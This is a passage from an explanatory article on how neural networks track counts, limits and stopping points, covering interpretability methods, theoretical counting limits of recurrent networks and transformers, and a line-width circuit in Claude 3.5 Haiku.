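# How neural networks represent counts, limits and stopping conditions

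## What must a network keep track of in order to stop at the right point?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. Neural networks now write text, produce images and operate software, and all of these tasks require stopping at the right point. A summary has a word limit, a line of print has a width, a picture of five apples should not contain a sixth, and a program that repairs a fault should stop changing things once the fault is gone. In ordinary software, a programmer would handle such cases with a counter and a comparison. A neural network has no hand-written counter, so if it keeps count, it learned to do so in training, and its developers have to find out afterwards how it does this.

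The study of such internal workings is called mechanistic interpretability, and counting was among its early findings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how Andrej Karpathy and colleagues examined individual units of text-predicting networks by hand in 2015. Some units tracked the length of the current line, and others tracked open quotation marks.

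### Count, limit, remaining distance, decision

Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words (the limit) and the model has written 94 (the current count). The remaining distance, which is the limit minus the current count, is 6. That number alone does not determine whether the model should stop. If the 94th word ends a sentence and the summary has covered its subject, the model should stop there. If the 94th word is "because", the model should continue and finish the summary within six words.

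Each of these can fail while the others work. The network may represent the count as 80 when it has written 94 words. The count may be right while the limit, which the user stated several pages earlier, no longer has any influence. Both numbers may be present without any part of the network comparing them. A network that correctly represents how many words remain can still begin a fifteen-word sentence that won't fit. All four failures produce the same visible result, a summary of 109 words.

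An outside system can supply one of the quantities and leave the rest to the model. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that does this for the company's Claude models. A developer sets a budget in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and the server inserts a running countdown into the conversation. In the worked example, Claude has 100,000 tokens for a security audit of some code. The countdown falls to about 95,000 after one round of work and 88,200 after the next, and is near 81,000 when Claude delivers its report and stops. The server does the subtraction, but Claude decides when to stop, and here it left about four fifths of the budget unspent because the report was finished.

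### How a language model produces text

A token is often a word or part of a word, and a rare word may take up several tokens. In OpenAI's (2025) *Harmony Response Format* for its gpt-oss models, the answer "2 + 2 = 4." is eight tokens, two of which are bare spaces. Even a perfect count of its tokens would therefore not give a model the number of words it had written.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table; this vector is the token's embedding. The embedding starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. Layers contain two sorts of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each position up to and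 including that one, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of the information at those positions in proportion to the weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. If h is the residual stream on entering a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

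Components only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus all of the components' outputs. It therefore makes sense to look for the components that contribute a count.

After the last layer, another table, the unembedding matrix, converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities with a standard formula, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. No variable in this loop stores the number of words so far, so the network has to recover it at every step from the text and from the activations (the internal values) that it computed at earlier positions. A recurrent network, the older design that Karpathy's group examined, carries forward a state of fixed size and updates it with each new symbol, which provides a more obvious place to store a count.

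The vocabulary also contains an end token. The stop probability is the probability of this token at a given step, given that the output has not already ended. The output can end at any step, so small errors in this probability accumulate. If the stop probability is one per cent at each of the first hundred steps, the chance that the text continues past all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent.

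### Stops the model issues and stops imposed from outside

The gpt-oss models have one special token for a finished answer, number 200002, and another, number 200012, for a request to run a tool such as a search engine. OpenAI instructs developers to halt generation when either appears. So even when the model signals a stop, the surrounding software has to recognize the token and end generation.

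Other stops don't depend on what the network writes. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains the stop reasons that come with Claude's responses. Claude can stop by ending its turn or calling a tool. The response may instead reach the developer's cap on tokens or fill the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. In both cases, the text breaks off. A custom stop sequence is an intermediate case. The developer chooses a string such as "END", and the software halts generation if the model writes it, whether or not the model was about to finish.

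A cap of 100 tokens will stop any model at 100 tokens, even one that cannot count, so only a stop that the model issues can show that it kept track. Even then, the cause may have nothing to do with a count. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns an empty response labeled as a natural ending. This often happens when developers add text after every tool result, because Claude follows the pattern that the user always speaks next and ends its turn. The countdown in a task budget is only advisory. Anthropic warns that Claude may overrun it when interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it, and recommends also setting a cap if developers need a firm limit.

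### Local regularities and global constraints

Much of what a generative network learns is local regularities, which one can check by looking at a small part of the output. For example, a capital letter follows a full stop, and the edge of a finger continues from one patch of an image into the next. A word limit is a global constraint, which applies to the whole output and can't be checked from any small part of it. Every sentence of the 109-word summary may be faultless, and each finger on a painted six-fingered hand may look right, even though the whole is wrong.

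Most image generators do not work from left to right, as language models do. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, revising the whole image at each one. It has no end token, so the number of apples in the image must be right when the last step ends. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) derives mathematically what such a model should produce if each point of the image takes account only of its surroundings. The theory reproduces the familiar pictures of people with the wrong number of limbs and attributes them to too much locality late in the process. According to *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), the theory's predictions closely match the output of trained models, image by image. The result covers convolutional networks, which are local by construction. Attention can link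 distant parts of an image, so miscounts in models that use it need a further explanation.

### Reading a count out of a network

A summary can run too long because the network failed to track the word count or because it failed to apply the limit. To distinguish these causes, researchers examine the activations, most often with a linear probe. They record the residual stream at many positions, label each vector h with the number of words so far, and fit a formula of the form count ≈ w·h + b. If the formula also predicts the count in new texts, the count is decodable.

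A successful probe is weaker evidence than it sounds. The number of words rises with the number of tokens, so a probe for words may be picking up position. A flexible probe can also find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the true ones. The main difficulty, which no such precaution removes, is that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Inspecting the probe more closely does not help. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that reads whether a statement is true and breaks its direction down into smaller features. The features best aligned with the probe were poor guides to behaviour. Removing a set chosen by taking into account how active the features were changed the model's answers 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three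 times as often as removing the best-aligned features.

The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the model would predict if the computation ended there. For example, it can show the end token rising in the ranking from layer to layer. However, intermediate layers may store information in a format that the matrix does not fit, so not finding a token is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Words made of several tokens also appear only in fragments.

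A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and label them by looking at the texts in which they are active. The method is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. However, Barez and colleagues note that between 10 and 50 per cent of features in a badly tuned autoencoder hardly ever activate, that several features may represent the same thing, and that a different random seed can produce a different set. A quantity also need not correspond to a single direction; researchers at Anthropic found the number of characters in a line represented along a curve.

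### Changing the network to see what it uses

These three methods only read the network's internal state. Testing whether the output depends on a count requires causal intervention, which means changing the network's representation of that count.

In patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a clean one and a corrupted one that differs in the relevant respect, and copies selected activations from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary for it. The paper's example depends on two words, "Nobel" and "Peace". Corrupting the clean run identifies the embeddings of both words, an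 attention head and a neuron, while restoration identifies only the neuron, because none of the other components is enough by itself. A comparison between a count and a limit also depends on two values, so when both are corrupted, restoring only the count might have no effect, even in a network that relies on it.

Patching can also give a false positive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patch along one direction may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. This happens when the direction combines two unrelated ones, the first of which varies with the quantity but doesn't affect later layers, while the second affects later layers but doesn't normally vary with the quantity. Patching along the combined direction makes the second vary with the first, which changes the output.

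Ablation removes activity. The crude method is to set it to zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for such experiments, points out that this takes the network outside its normal range. A fall in accuracy may then reflect general damage. A finer method removes only the part of h along a probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Steering instead adds a direction v with a chosen strength α, replacing h with h + αv. If adding a "more words written" direction makes a model finish sooner, the direction influences stopping, but it could do so either by raising the count or by making the style terser.

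Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied several of these methods to the same small networks. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets of many types, such as ([{}]), where the network must predict which bracket closes next. The nesting depth in this string is a running count that rises and falls: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A linear probe could read the depth with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but ablating the probe's directions there did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Patching located the computation in the second layer's attention, since restoring activations before that step did not help, while restoring them just after it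 fully repaired performance.

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys of the attention head, and found that the depth and distance directions help steer attention to the right bracket. This suggests that these networks do use depth. To choose a closing bracket, a network only needs to know the type of the last bracket still open. It needs depth to tell whether the string may end, but the accuracy figures do not cover that.

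A probe can also understate how much a position affects the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts simple shapes. In its middle layers, a probe finds only a faint trace of the total in the positions that contain a shape. Yet copying the activation at one of these positions from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. With three or four shapes, the same operation moved the answer towards the right total but often fell short, so these positions influence the count without containing it exactly.

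## Can these networks count exactly, even in principle?

Probes and interventions examine trained networks. A separate question is whether an architecture can hold an exact count at all, however well it is trained. Mathematics can partly answer this, and the answer differs between recurrent networks and transformers.

### Recurrent networks and the running total

A standard test uses strings such as aaabbb, which consist of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ for short. The network reads a string once, from left to right, then accepts it if it has this form and rejects it otherwise. Because n can be any number, the network can't rely on a memorized list of cases and has to count the a's and check that the number of b's matches.

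The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with a store called the memory cell. At step t, each entry c of the cell changes according to

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ.

For each symbol, the network computes two gates between 0 and 1. The gate fₜ sets how much of a cell's old value to keep, and iₜ sets how much of a new value gₜ, between −1 and 1, to add. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that this rule can serve as a counter if both gates stay at 1 and gₜ is +1 for each a and −1 for each b. On aaabbb, the cell's value runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the network accepts a string if the final value is 0 and no a came after a b. Recognizing strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ takes two such cells.

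The GRU (gated recurrent unit) looks like a simpler version of the same thing, but its update is

hₜ = zₜ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ)·gₜ.

The two weights in a GRU sum to one, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, and it can never leave that range. A GRU could encode a count within the range, for example by halving a value each time it reads an a, but a computer can store only finitely many values between −1 and 1, so this works only up to some maximum count. The plain recurrent network also keeps its state between −1 and 1 and has the same limit.

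Weiss and colleagues then trained an LSTM and a GRU on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many once n passed 38, well within its training range. Plots of the LSTM's cell show entries that climb steadily and then fall, even on a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's that the network got wrong.

The LSTM fails on long strings because its gates never quite reach 1. A trained network may add 0.99 for every a and subtract 0.98 for every b. After 50 of each the counter stands at 0.5, and after 100 of each it stands at 1, so it takes another b to bring the counter back near zero. This happened beyond n = 256, where the LSTM rejected the correct string and accepted one with an extra b. Rounding also limits counting, but only at much larger numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216.

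### Attention gives a proportion

A transformer has no memory cell to increment. Because attention weights sum to one, a head takes an average over earlier positions. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that writing a sequence out twice in a row doubles every count but leaves the averages the same. An attention layer with no information about position therefore cannot tell the two sequences apart. It can compute that four ninths of the tokens are a's, but to get the count of four it also needs something such as the length of the sequence or a marker that occurs exactly once.

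In their example, "a a b b a c c d a", the task is to count how often the last token occurs, and the answer is 4. The sequence length n is 9 and the vocabulary size m is 4. The embedding dimension d is the number of entries in each token's vector, and is unrelated to the token "d" in the sequence.

If d is at least m, each token can have its own entry in the vector. Let "a" be (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" be (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. An attention head whose queries and keys are all zero gives each of the nine positions a weight of 1/9, and its output is (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9). Multiplying this by 9 gives a histogram of the sequence, (4, 2, 2, 1). The residual stream still holds the last token's vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), which the MLP uses to pick out the right entry. For each entry, the MLP computes max(0, share) if the entry belongs to the last token, which gives 4/9, and max(0, share − 1) otherwise, which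 gives 0. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one layer, one head and an MLP of width d are enough. Their theorem allows a different network for each length n, so the factor of 9 can be part of the weights. A single network for all lengths would need some way to obtain n.

When the vocabulary is larger than the dimension, as it is in ordinary language models, usually many times over, the token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so the counts can be wrong. Suppose the vectors for "a" and "b" have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2. Every "b" then adds 0.2 to the reading for "a", which comes out as 4.4.

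Yehudai and colleagues show that no choice of vectors avoids this. If m ≥ 2d, some pair of unit vectors must have a dot product of at least 1/√(2d − 1) in size. If half of the n tokens in a sequence are the one to count and the other half are its partner in that pair, the histogram is off by at least (n/2)/√(2d − 1), which is about 4.4 when d = 64 and n = 100. Setting n = d gives the bound as the paper states it, an error of Ω(√n), which means at least some constant times √n for large n. With d fixed, the error grows faster, in proportion to n. The bound applies only to this way of counting, so it doesn't settle whether a transformer could count in another way.

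### Attending only to matching tokens

It can, at a price. In the alternative that Yehudai and colleagues call CountAttend, the last token gives a high attention score T to tokens identical to itself and a score of about 0 to the rest. Softmax turns a score s into a weight proportional to eˢ, so in the example each "a" receives

eᵀ / (4eᵀ + 5),

which is close to 1/4 when T is large. A positional embedding, a vector that tells the network where a token stands, gives the last token a 1 in an entry where all the others have 0. The average in that entry is then the last token's own weight, 1/4. The MLP turns this into 4 by computing 1/x. With T = 5 the result is 4.03, near enough to round. For longer sequences, T has to grow with the logarithm of n, or the many small weights on other tokens add up.

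This works even when d is only a little larger than log m. The division is the step that needs many hidden units. The shares for counts of 4 and 5 differ by 0.05, but those for 100 and 101 differ by less than 0.0001. An MLP with one hidden layer of units that compute max(0, x) can only produce a graph made of straight segments, and each segment stays within 0.5 of 1/x for only a few neighbouring counts. The width must therefore grow in proportion to n. The construction in the paper uses four units per possible count, or 36 for nine tokens and 400,000 for a context of 100,000.

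A more general theorem covers any number of layers, provided that the weights stay within bounds. For some sequence of N + 1 tokens, the error is at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)ᴸ·R / (m^(1/d) − 1).

L is the number of layers and H the number of heads in each. K₁ limits the size of the value matrices, which determine what a head passes on, K₂ limits how steeply an MLP's output can change, and R limits the length of the token vectors. The proof takes the two tokens whose vectors lie closest together and compares N copies of one with N copies of the other, asking for the count of the same token both times. The correct answers differ by N but the inputs hardly differ, so the network has to amplify a tiny difference.

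If m grows while d stays fixed, m^(1/d) grows, the subtracted term shrinks, and the guaranteed error approaches N/2. (The paper's commentary on the theorem incorrectly describes m^(1/d) as approaching 1 in this case.) If d grows instead, m^(1/d) approaches 1 and the bound weakens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the theorem divides the network's amplifying power by about 14 when d = 4 but multiplies it by about 92 when d = 1,000. It therefore rules out very little for networks with embeddings as wide as those of large language models.

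Finding the count of the most frequent token, whichever it is, is harder. For a single layer, Yehudai and colleagues prove that

dhp ≥ Ω(min{m, n}),

where h is the number of heads, p the number of bits in each stored number, and min{m, n} the smaller of vocabulary size and sequence length. Suppose the first half of the sequence lists the members of one set and the second half those of another. Some token occurs twice only if the sets overlap, and a classic result in communication theory is that two parties who each hold one set must exchange about n bits to find out. In a one-layer transformer, the first half can influence the final answer only through h averages of d numbers with p bits each, or dhp bits in all. The size of the MLP makes no difference. The argument stops at one layer, because a further layer can draw on intermediate results at all n positions.

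When Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with d between 16 and 64, errors rose with vocabulary size m until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Wider embeddings, more layers and more heads delayed this but did not prevent it. The trend fits the theory, but performance declined gradually, whereas the paper's abstract describes a strict drop once m exceeds d.

### Comparing counts without knowing them

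To decide whether to stop, a network needs only a yes-or-no answer, not a number. For example, it may need to determine whether the text has reached the limit and whether all the open brackets have closed. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) defined a small programming language for such questions, C-RASP, and proved that every C-RASP program can be translated into a transformer. The language's basic operation counts the positions so far at which some condition holds, and programs can add, subtract and compare these counts.

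To check a string of brackets, for example, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It marks a violation wherever there are more closing brackets than opening ones. At the end, it accepts the string if there are no violations and the totals are equal. The string "())(" has two of each kind, but its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the program rejects it.

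In the translation, a head at position i that attends equally to everything so far, including a start marker, stores a count C as C/(i + 1). Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so the network can compare them without undoing the division. It can also compare a count with a fixed number such as 100. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its count is stored as 1/(i + 1), which the network can multiply by 100 to get 100/(i + 1). The network can therefore apply a rule such as "at most 100 words" if it can tell where words begin.

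How much a transformer can express beyond this depends on how it rounds its numbers. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, assumed fixed precision everywhere. If the smallest positive number the network can store is 0.01, equal weights over more than 200 positions all round to zero and the head receives nothing. They proved that such transformers can express exactly what can be built from the question "has this happened before?". That still allows a check for 1,000 a's, by asking for an a that has an earlier a, and so on, but a direct translation would take 1,000 layers. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, used an equivalent but more compact description, a part of C-RASP in which programs may compare counts only with constants. With this description, the same check needs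 only one layer. Fixed precision rules out comparing two counts that can both grow without limit, as aⁿbⁿ requires.

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, relaxed the assumption slightly by rounding everything except the sums inside attention. These transformers match C-RASP exactly, layer for layer, so a program that nests counts three deep needs three layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many alternating blocks of a's and b's a network can verify. In theory, three layers are enough for five blocks but two are not. In training, networks with three layers reached 100 per cent accuracy on five blocks, while those with two reached 51 per cent.

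Transformers can go beyond C-RASP, which handles only sums of counts, if their precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) showed how to multiply counts by averaging twice. In "a a b b a c c d a" plus an end marker, 4 of the 10 symbols are a's, so the first average is 0.4. If the next layer keeps this value at the a's, sets it to 0 elsewhere and averages again, the result is 0.16, or 4²/10². They also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 letters to test whether the number of b's was at most a given power of the number of a's. These transformers were still right at least 94 per cent of the time on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters.

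### What training finds

These constructions use hand-chosen weights, which training may never reach. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained transformers of up to four layers to output a running count of identical tokens. They trained the models on counts from 1 to 50 and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. With several kinds of positional embedding, accuracy was 100 per cent inside the trained range and zero outside it.

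This result overstates the networks' weakness, because they had never had to output "51". Teaching them the sequence of number words up to 100 did not help. Chang and Bisk therefore started some sequences at a higher number, so that a network might, for example, count on from 45. Training then included every number up to 100, but never more than 50 items to count. The best of five four-layer networks with rotary embeddings, which encode distance by rotating queries and keys, reached 98.9 per cent accuracy beyond the trained range. With other ways of encoding position, the best results ranged from 46 to 84 per cent. Even the rotary network failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training ones.

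No position encoding was best on every task. When counting modulo 10, starting again after every tenth item, networks with rotary position embeddings could not fit even the training data, while those with either of two kinds of absolute position embedding got perfect results. The choice of encoding should matter less if counting came naturally to transformers.

A one-layer LSTM generalized perfectly on all of these tasks, and a plain recurrent network nearly did. This is consistent with the proof by Weiss and colleagues, because a squashed state can still hold a count of 100. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and RWKV did much worse. Chang and Bisk suspect the cause is the simpler update rule in these designs, which allows training on all positions in parallel.

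*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tests seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training them. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. Small transformers learned majority (are there more ones than zeros?) on up to 32 symbols and still solved it on 256. They failed on parity (is the number of ones even?), although some of the theories class both tasks as easy. Even on strings of eight bits, of which only 256 exist, accuracy on the training examples stayed between 50 and 59 per cent. The failure therefore seems to occur because training doesn't find suitable weights. A leading explanation is that changing any single bit changes the answer, so good solutions lie in narrow, isolated regions that training rarely reaches.

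Bracket strings of unlimited depth show the same gap. The short C-RASP program for them translates into a transformer that works at any length. Altabaa and colleagues trained 27 configurations five times each, and one of the 135 runs generalized to the longest strings. The model in that run had a start marker and no positional embeddings, like the transformer translated from the program.

Some researchers have proposed that transformers generalize to longer inputs exactly when a C-RASP program exists for the task. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the supporting proofs assume an idealized learner that settles on a single algorithm as its training inputs get longer. Parity with a cap on the number of a's seems to contradict the proposal, because a program exists for it but trained networks fail when the cap is around 50.

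Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure on parity to the length of the program, which has to list every permitted count (0, 2, 4 and so on). Their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of that list. The program for "more than k a's" only has to write down k, and the bound for this task grows far more slowly. Networks did generalize well on it. An upper bound cannot prove that parity needs so many examples, but the bounds are consistent with how networks performed on both tasks. These results are also encouraging for word limits, which resemble the "more than k" task.

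None of this determines what a large trained model does. Altabaa and colleagues also tested pretrained language models on majority without letting them reason step by step. The models failed on long inputs, even though small transformers trained for the task had succeeded. The impossibility results don't determine what a large model does either, because some cover only a single layer or a single method of counting, and all of them concern one pass through the network. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can in theory carry out any computation. In practice, a language model doesn't have to count without bound. Lines of print rarely exceed a hundred or so characters, so a method that works only over that range is good enough for ending them in the right place.

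## How does a language model compare a count with a limit?

Emails, source code and scanned documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width, each ending in a newline character. To predict the newlines, a language model has to track the length of the current line and compare it with the maximum width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. The paper gives the most complete account so far of a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) that keeps a count and acts on it.

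In the paper's main example, the line limit is 50 characters. The third line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. It does not fit, and Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which needs 5 characters, and Haiku continues on the same line.

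Haiku receives tokens, which are not labeled with their character counts. The limit does not appear in the text either, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The first line in the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so that line alone is compatible with any limit from 49 to 52.

Gurnee and colleagues removed all newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line. The researchers first looked for the mechanism with probes and patching, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They made more progress with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features across several layers.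 They used these features to build an attribution graph, which maps how features strengthen or weaken one another on a single prompt.

### Adding up the lengths of tokens

Token embeddings already contain information about token length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each length from one to 14 characters, and the averages lay roughly on a circle. Attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running count. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis because they found that attention affects the count about four times as much.

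Because attention only averages, the counting heads use the last newline as a fixed reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the newline. As the line gets longer, the head spreads its attention over the most recent tokens until the newline receives none. The newline's share of attention therefore indicates how many tokens the line contains, and the head converts this number into characters at about four per token.

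Suppose a head attends only to the newline for s tokens and then spreads its attention over up to r tokens. During the first stage, its output represents about 4s characters. Once the newline receives no attention, the output represents about 4(s + r). With s = 4 and r = 8, these estimates are 16 and 48. The head then raises the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. If the 42 characters in the example made up nine tokens, the basic rule of four characters per token would give 36, and the adjustment for long words such as "element" would have to add the other six.

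Each head gives a rough estimate, but different heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points, so together they cover the whole line. The five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, meaning they account for 93% of its variation. Heads in the second layer work in much the same way but can refine the first layer's estimate. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach an R² of 0.97.

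### Why the count lies on a curve

After these two layers, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the network represents the count with ten features, each responding over a limited range, rather than as an amount along one direction. Two of them are active at the word "called" in the example, one responding at about 35 to 55 characters and the other at about 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, so the second feature is active even though the count at "called" is only 42. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strength shows where between them the count lies. The ranges become wider as the count rises, so the features distinguish large counts less finely than small ones.

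The ten features are pieces of a single curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. In these six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Such a curve is a count manifold, meaning that position along it in the activation space represents a count. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a sparse autoencoder can capture a curve. It can use a compact group of features that together span the whole curve, or it can tile the curve with features that each cover one stretch, as the features in Haiku do.

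If a model placed counts along a straight line, large counts would need long vectors, because neighbouring counts have to lie far enough apart to stand out from noise. If 1 were a vector of length 1, 150 would be a vector of length 150. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before using them, which would remove much of the difference between counts. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

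The other disadvantage concerns the comparison with the limit. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product. If the count i and the width k both lay on straight lines, the product would be proportional to i × k. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 100 and a width of 120 would give 12,000, even though the second line has more room left. Nothing in the product marks the point where the two numbers are close. The simplest curve, a circle, already solves this. With i at the angle θi and k at the angle θk, the dot product is

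(cos θi, sin θi) · (cos θk, sin θk) = cos(θ(k − i)),

which depends only on the remaining distance, k − i, and is largest when that distance is zero. Turning the count by an extra angle θε moves the peak to k − i = ε, so that the head responds most strongly when ε characters remain. A rotation is a linear operation, which the head's query and key matrices can carry out.

However, a single circle would be too coarse to separate nearby counts clearly. If a full turn takes 150 characters, a difference of eight characters is an angle of 19 degrees, which lowers the dot product only from 1 to 0.94. Adding dimensions in which the curve turns faster makes the peak sharper.

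The curve also has ripples. Ideally, the vector for 42 would resemble those for 41 and 43 and be at right angles to the vectors for distant counts, but this would take about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves in the ideal pattern of similarity. A sum of so few waves cannot drop from its peak to zero and stay there, so it overshoots into negative values and then rises again. The vectors in Haiku show this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors of nearby counts are similar, those of counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and at still greater distances the similarity is slightly positive again.

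The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the others. Ripples are therefore expected when many ordered values have to fit into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call the rippled curve optimal, which holds for their simplified model. In Haiku, however, describing the curve with regular waves explains up to 10 per cent less of the variance than PCA with the same number of dimensions, because regular waves do not allow for the loss of precision at large counts.

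### Rotating the count against the width

The model represents the count at ordinary tokens, and at newline tokens it represents the width of the line that just ended. Each quantity has its own curve, and the two curves are only loosely aligned in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured this alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The vector for a count was most similar to the vector for the equal width, with a similarity of only about 0.25.

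A boundary head applies its query matrix to the count at the current token and its key matrix to the width at the newline, which rotates one curve so that it nearly lines up with the other. Their cosine similarity then rises to nearly 1 and is highest where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whether the limit is 50 characters or 120. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

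Haiku uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. One would not be enough, because its output is much the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with a different point for each number of characters remaining. With 8 characters left, as in the example, the first and third heads supply most of the information.

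Several heads are also needed to produce a curve, because a single head's output can be only about as curved as its inputs. The counting heads in the first layer each write along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the network, some features respond to the remaining distance whatever the next word is. Later layers combine this distance with a prediction of the next word. In the example, a feature that favours "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching boundary both activate a third feature, which is active only when the next word is too long for the line. This third feature raises the probability of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Other features lower the probability of the newline when the word only just fits.

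Gurnee and colleagues studied this step near the end of the network by averaging the activations for each remaining distance and each length of the next token from 1 to 15 characters. The two quantities lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, meaning that they vary in directions almost at right angles to each other. If each quantity is drawn on one axis, the example with "aluminum" is the point (8, 10), for 8 characters left and 10 needed, and the example with "tin" is (8, 5). A diagonal line separates the points where the word fits from those where it does not, and a plane does the same in the real activation space. If both quantities were added along one axis, 8 characters left with 10 needed would look the same as 10 left with 8 needed.

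On real text, this plane separated the places where a newline belongs from other places with an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given a random place of each kind, it ranks them correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the errors come from Haiku's prediction of the next word, which may be wrong even when the count is right.

The plane cannot be the whole mechanism, because many words have several tokens, and the length of the first token is not enough to determine whether the whole word fits. In principle, a model could also move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines.

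The remaining distance still helps predict the next word after a line has ended. If a line breaks with 8 characters left, the next word must have at least 8 letters, as "aluminum" does, because a shorter one would have fitted. Haiku has features that record how early a line ended, which help it make this prediction.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Haiku uses the count manifold by two kinds of causal intervention. First they ablated its subspace at an early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

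a′ = a − μ(42) + μ(c).

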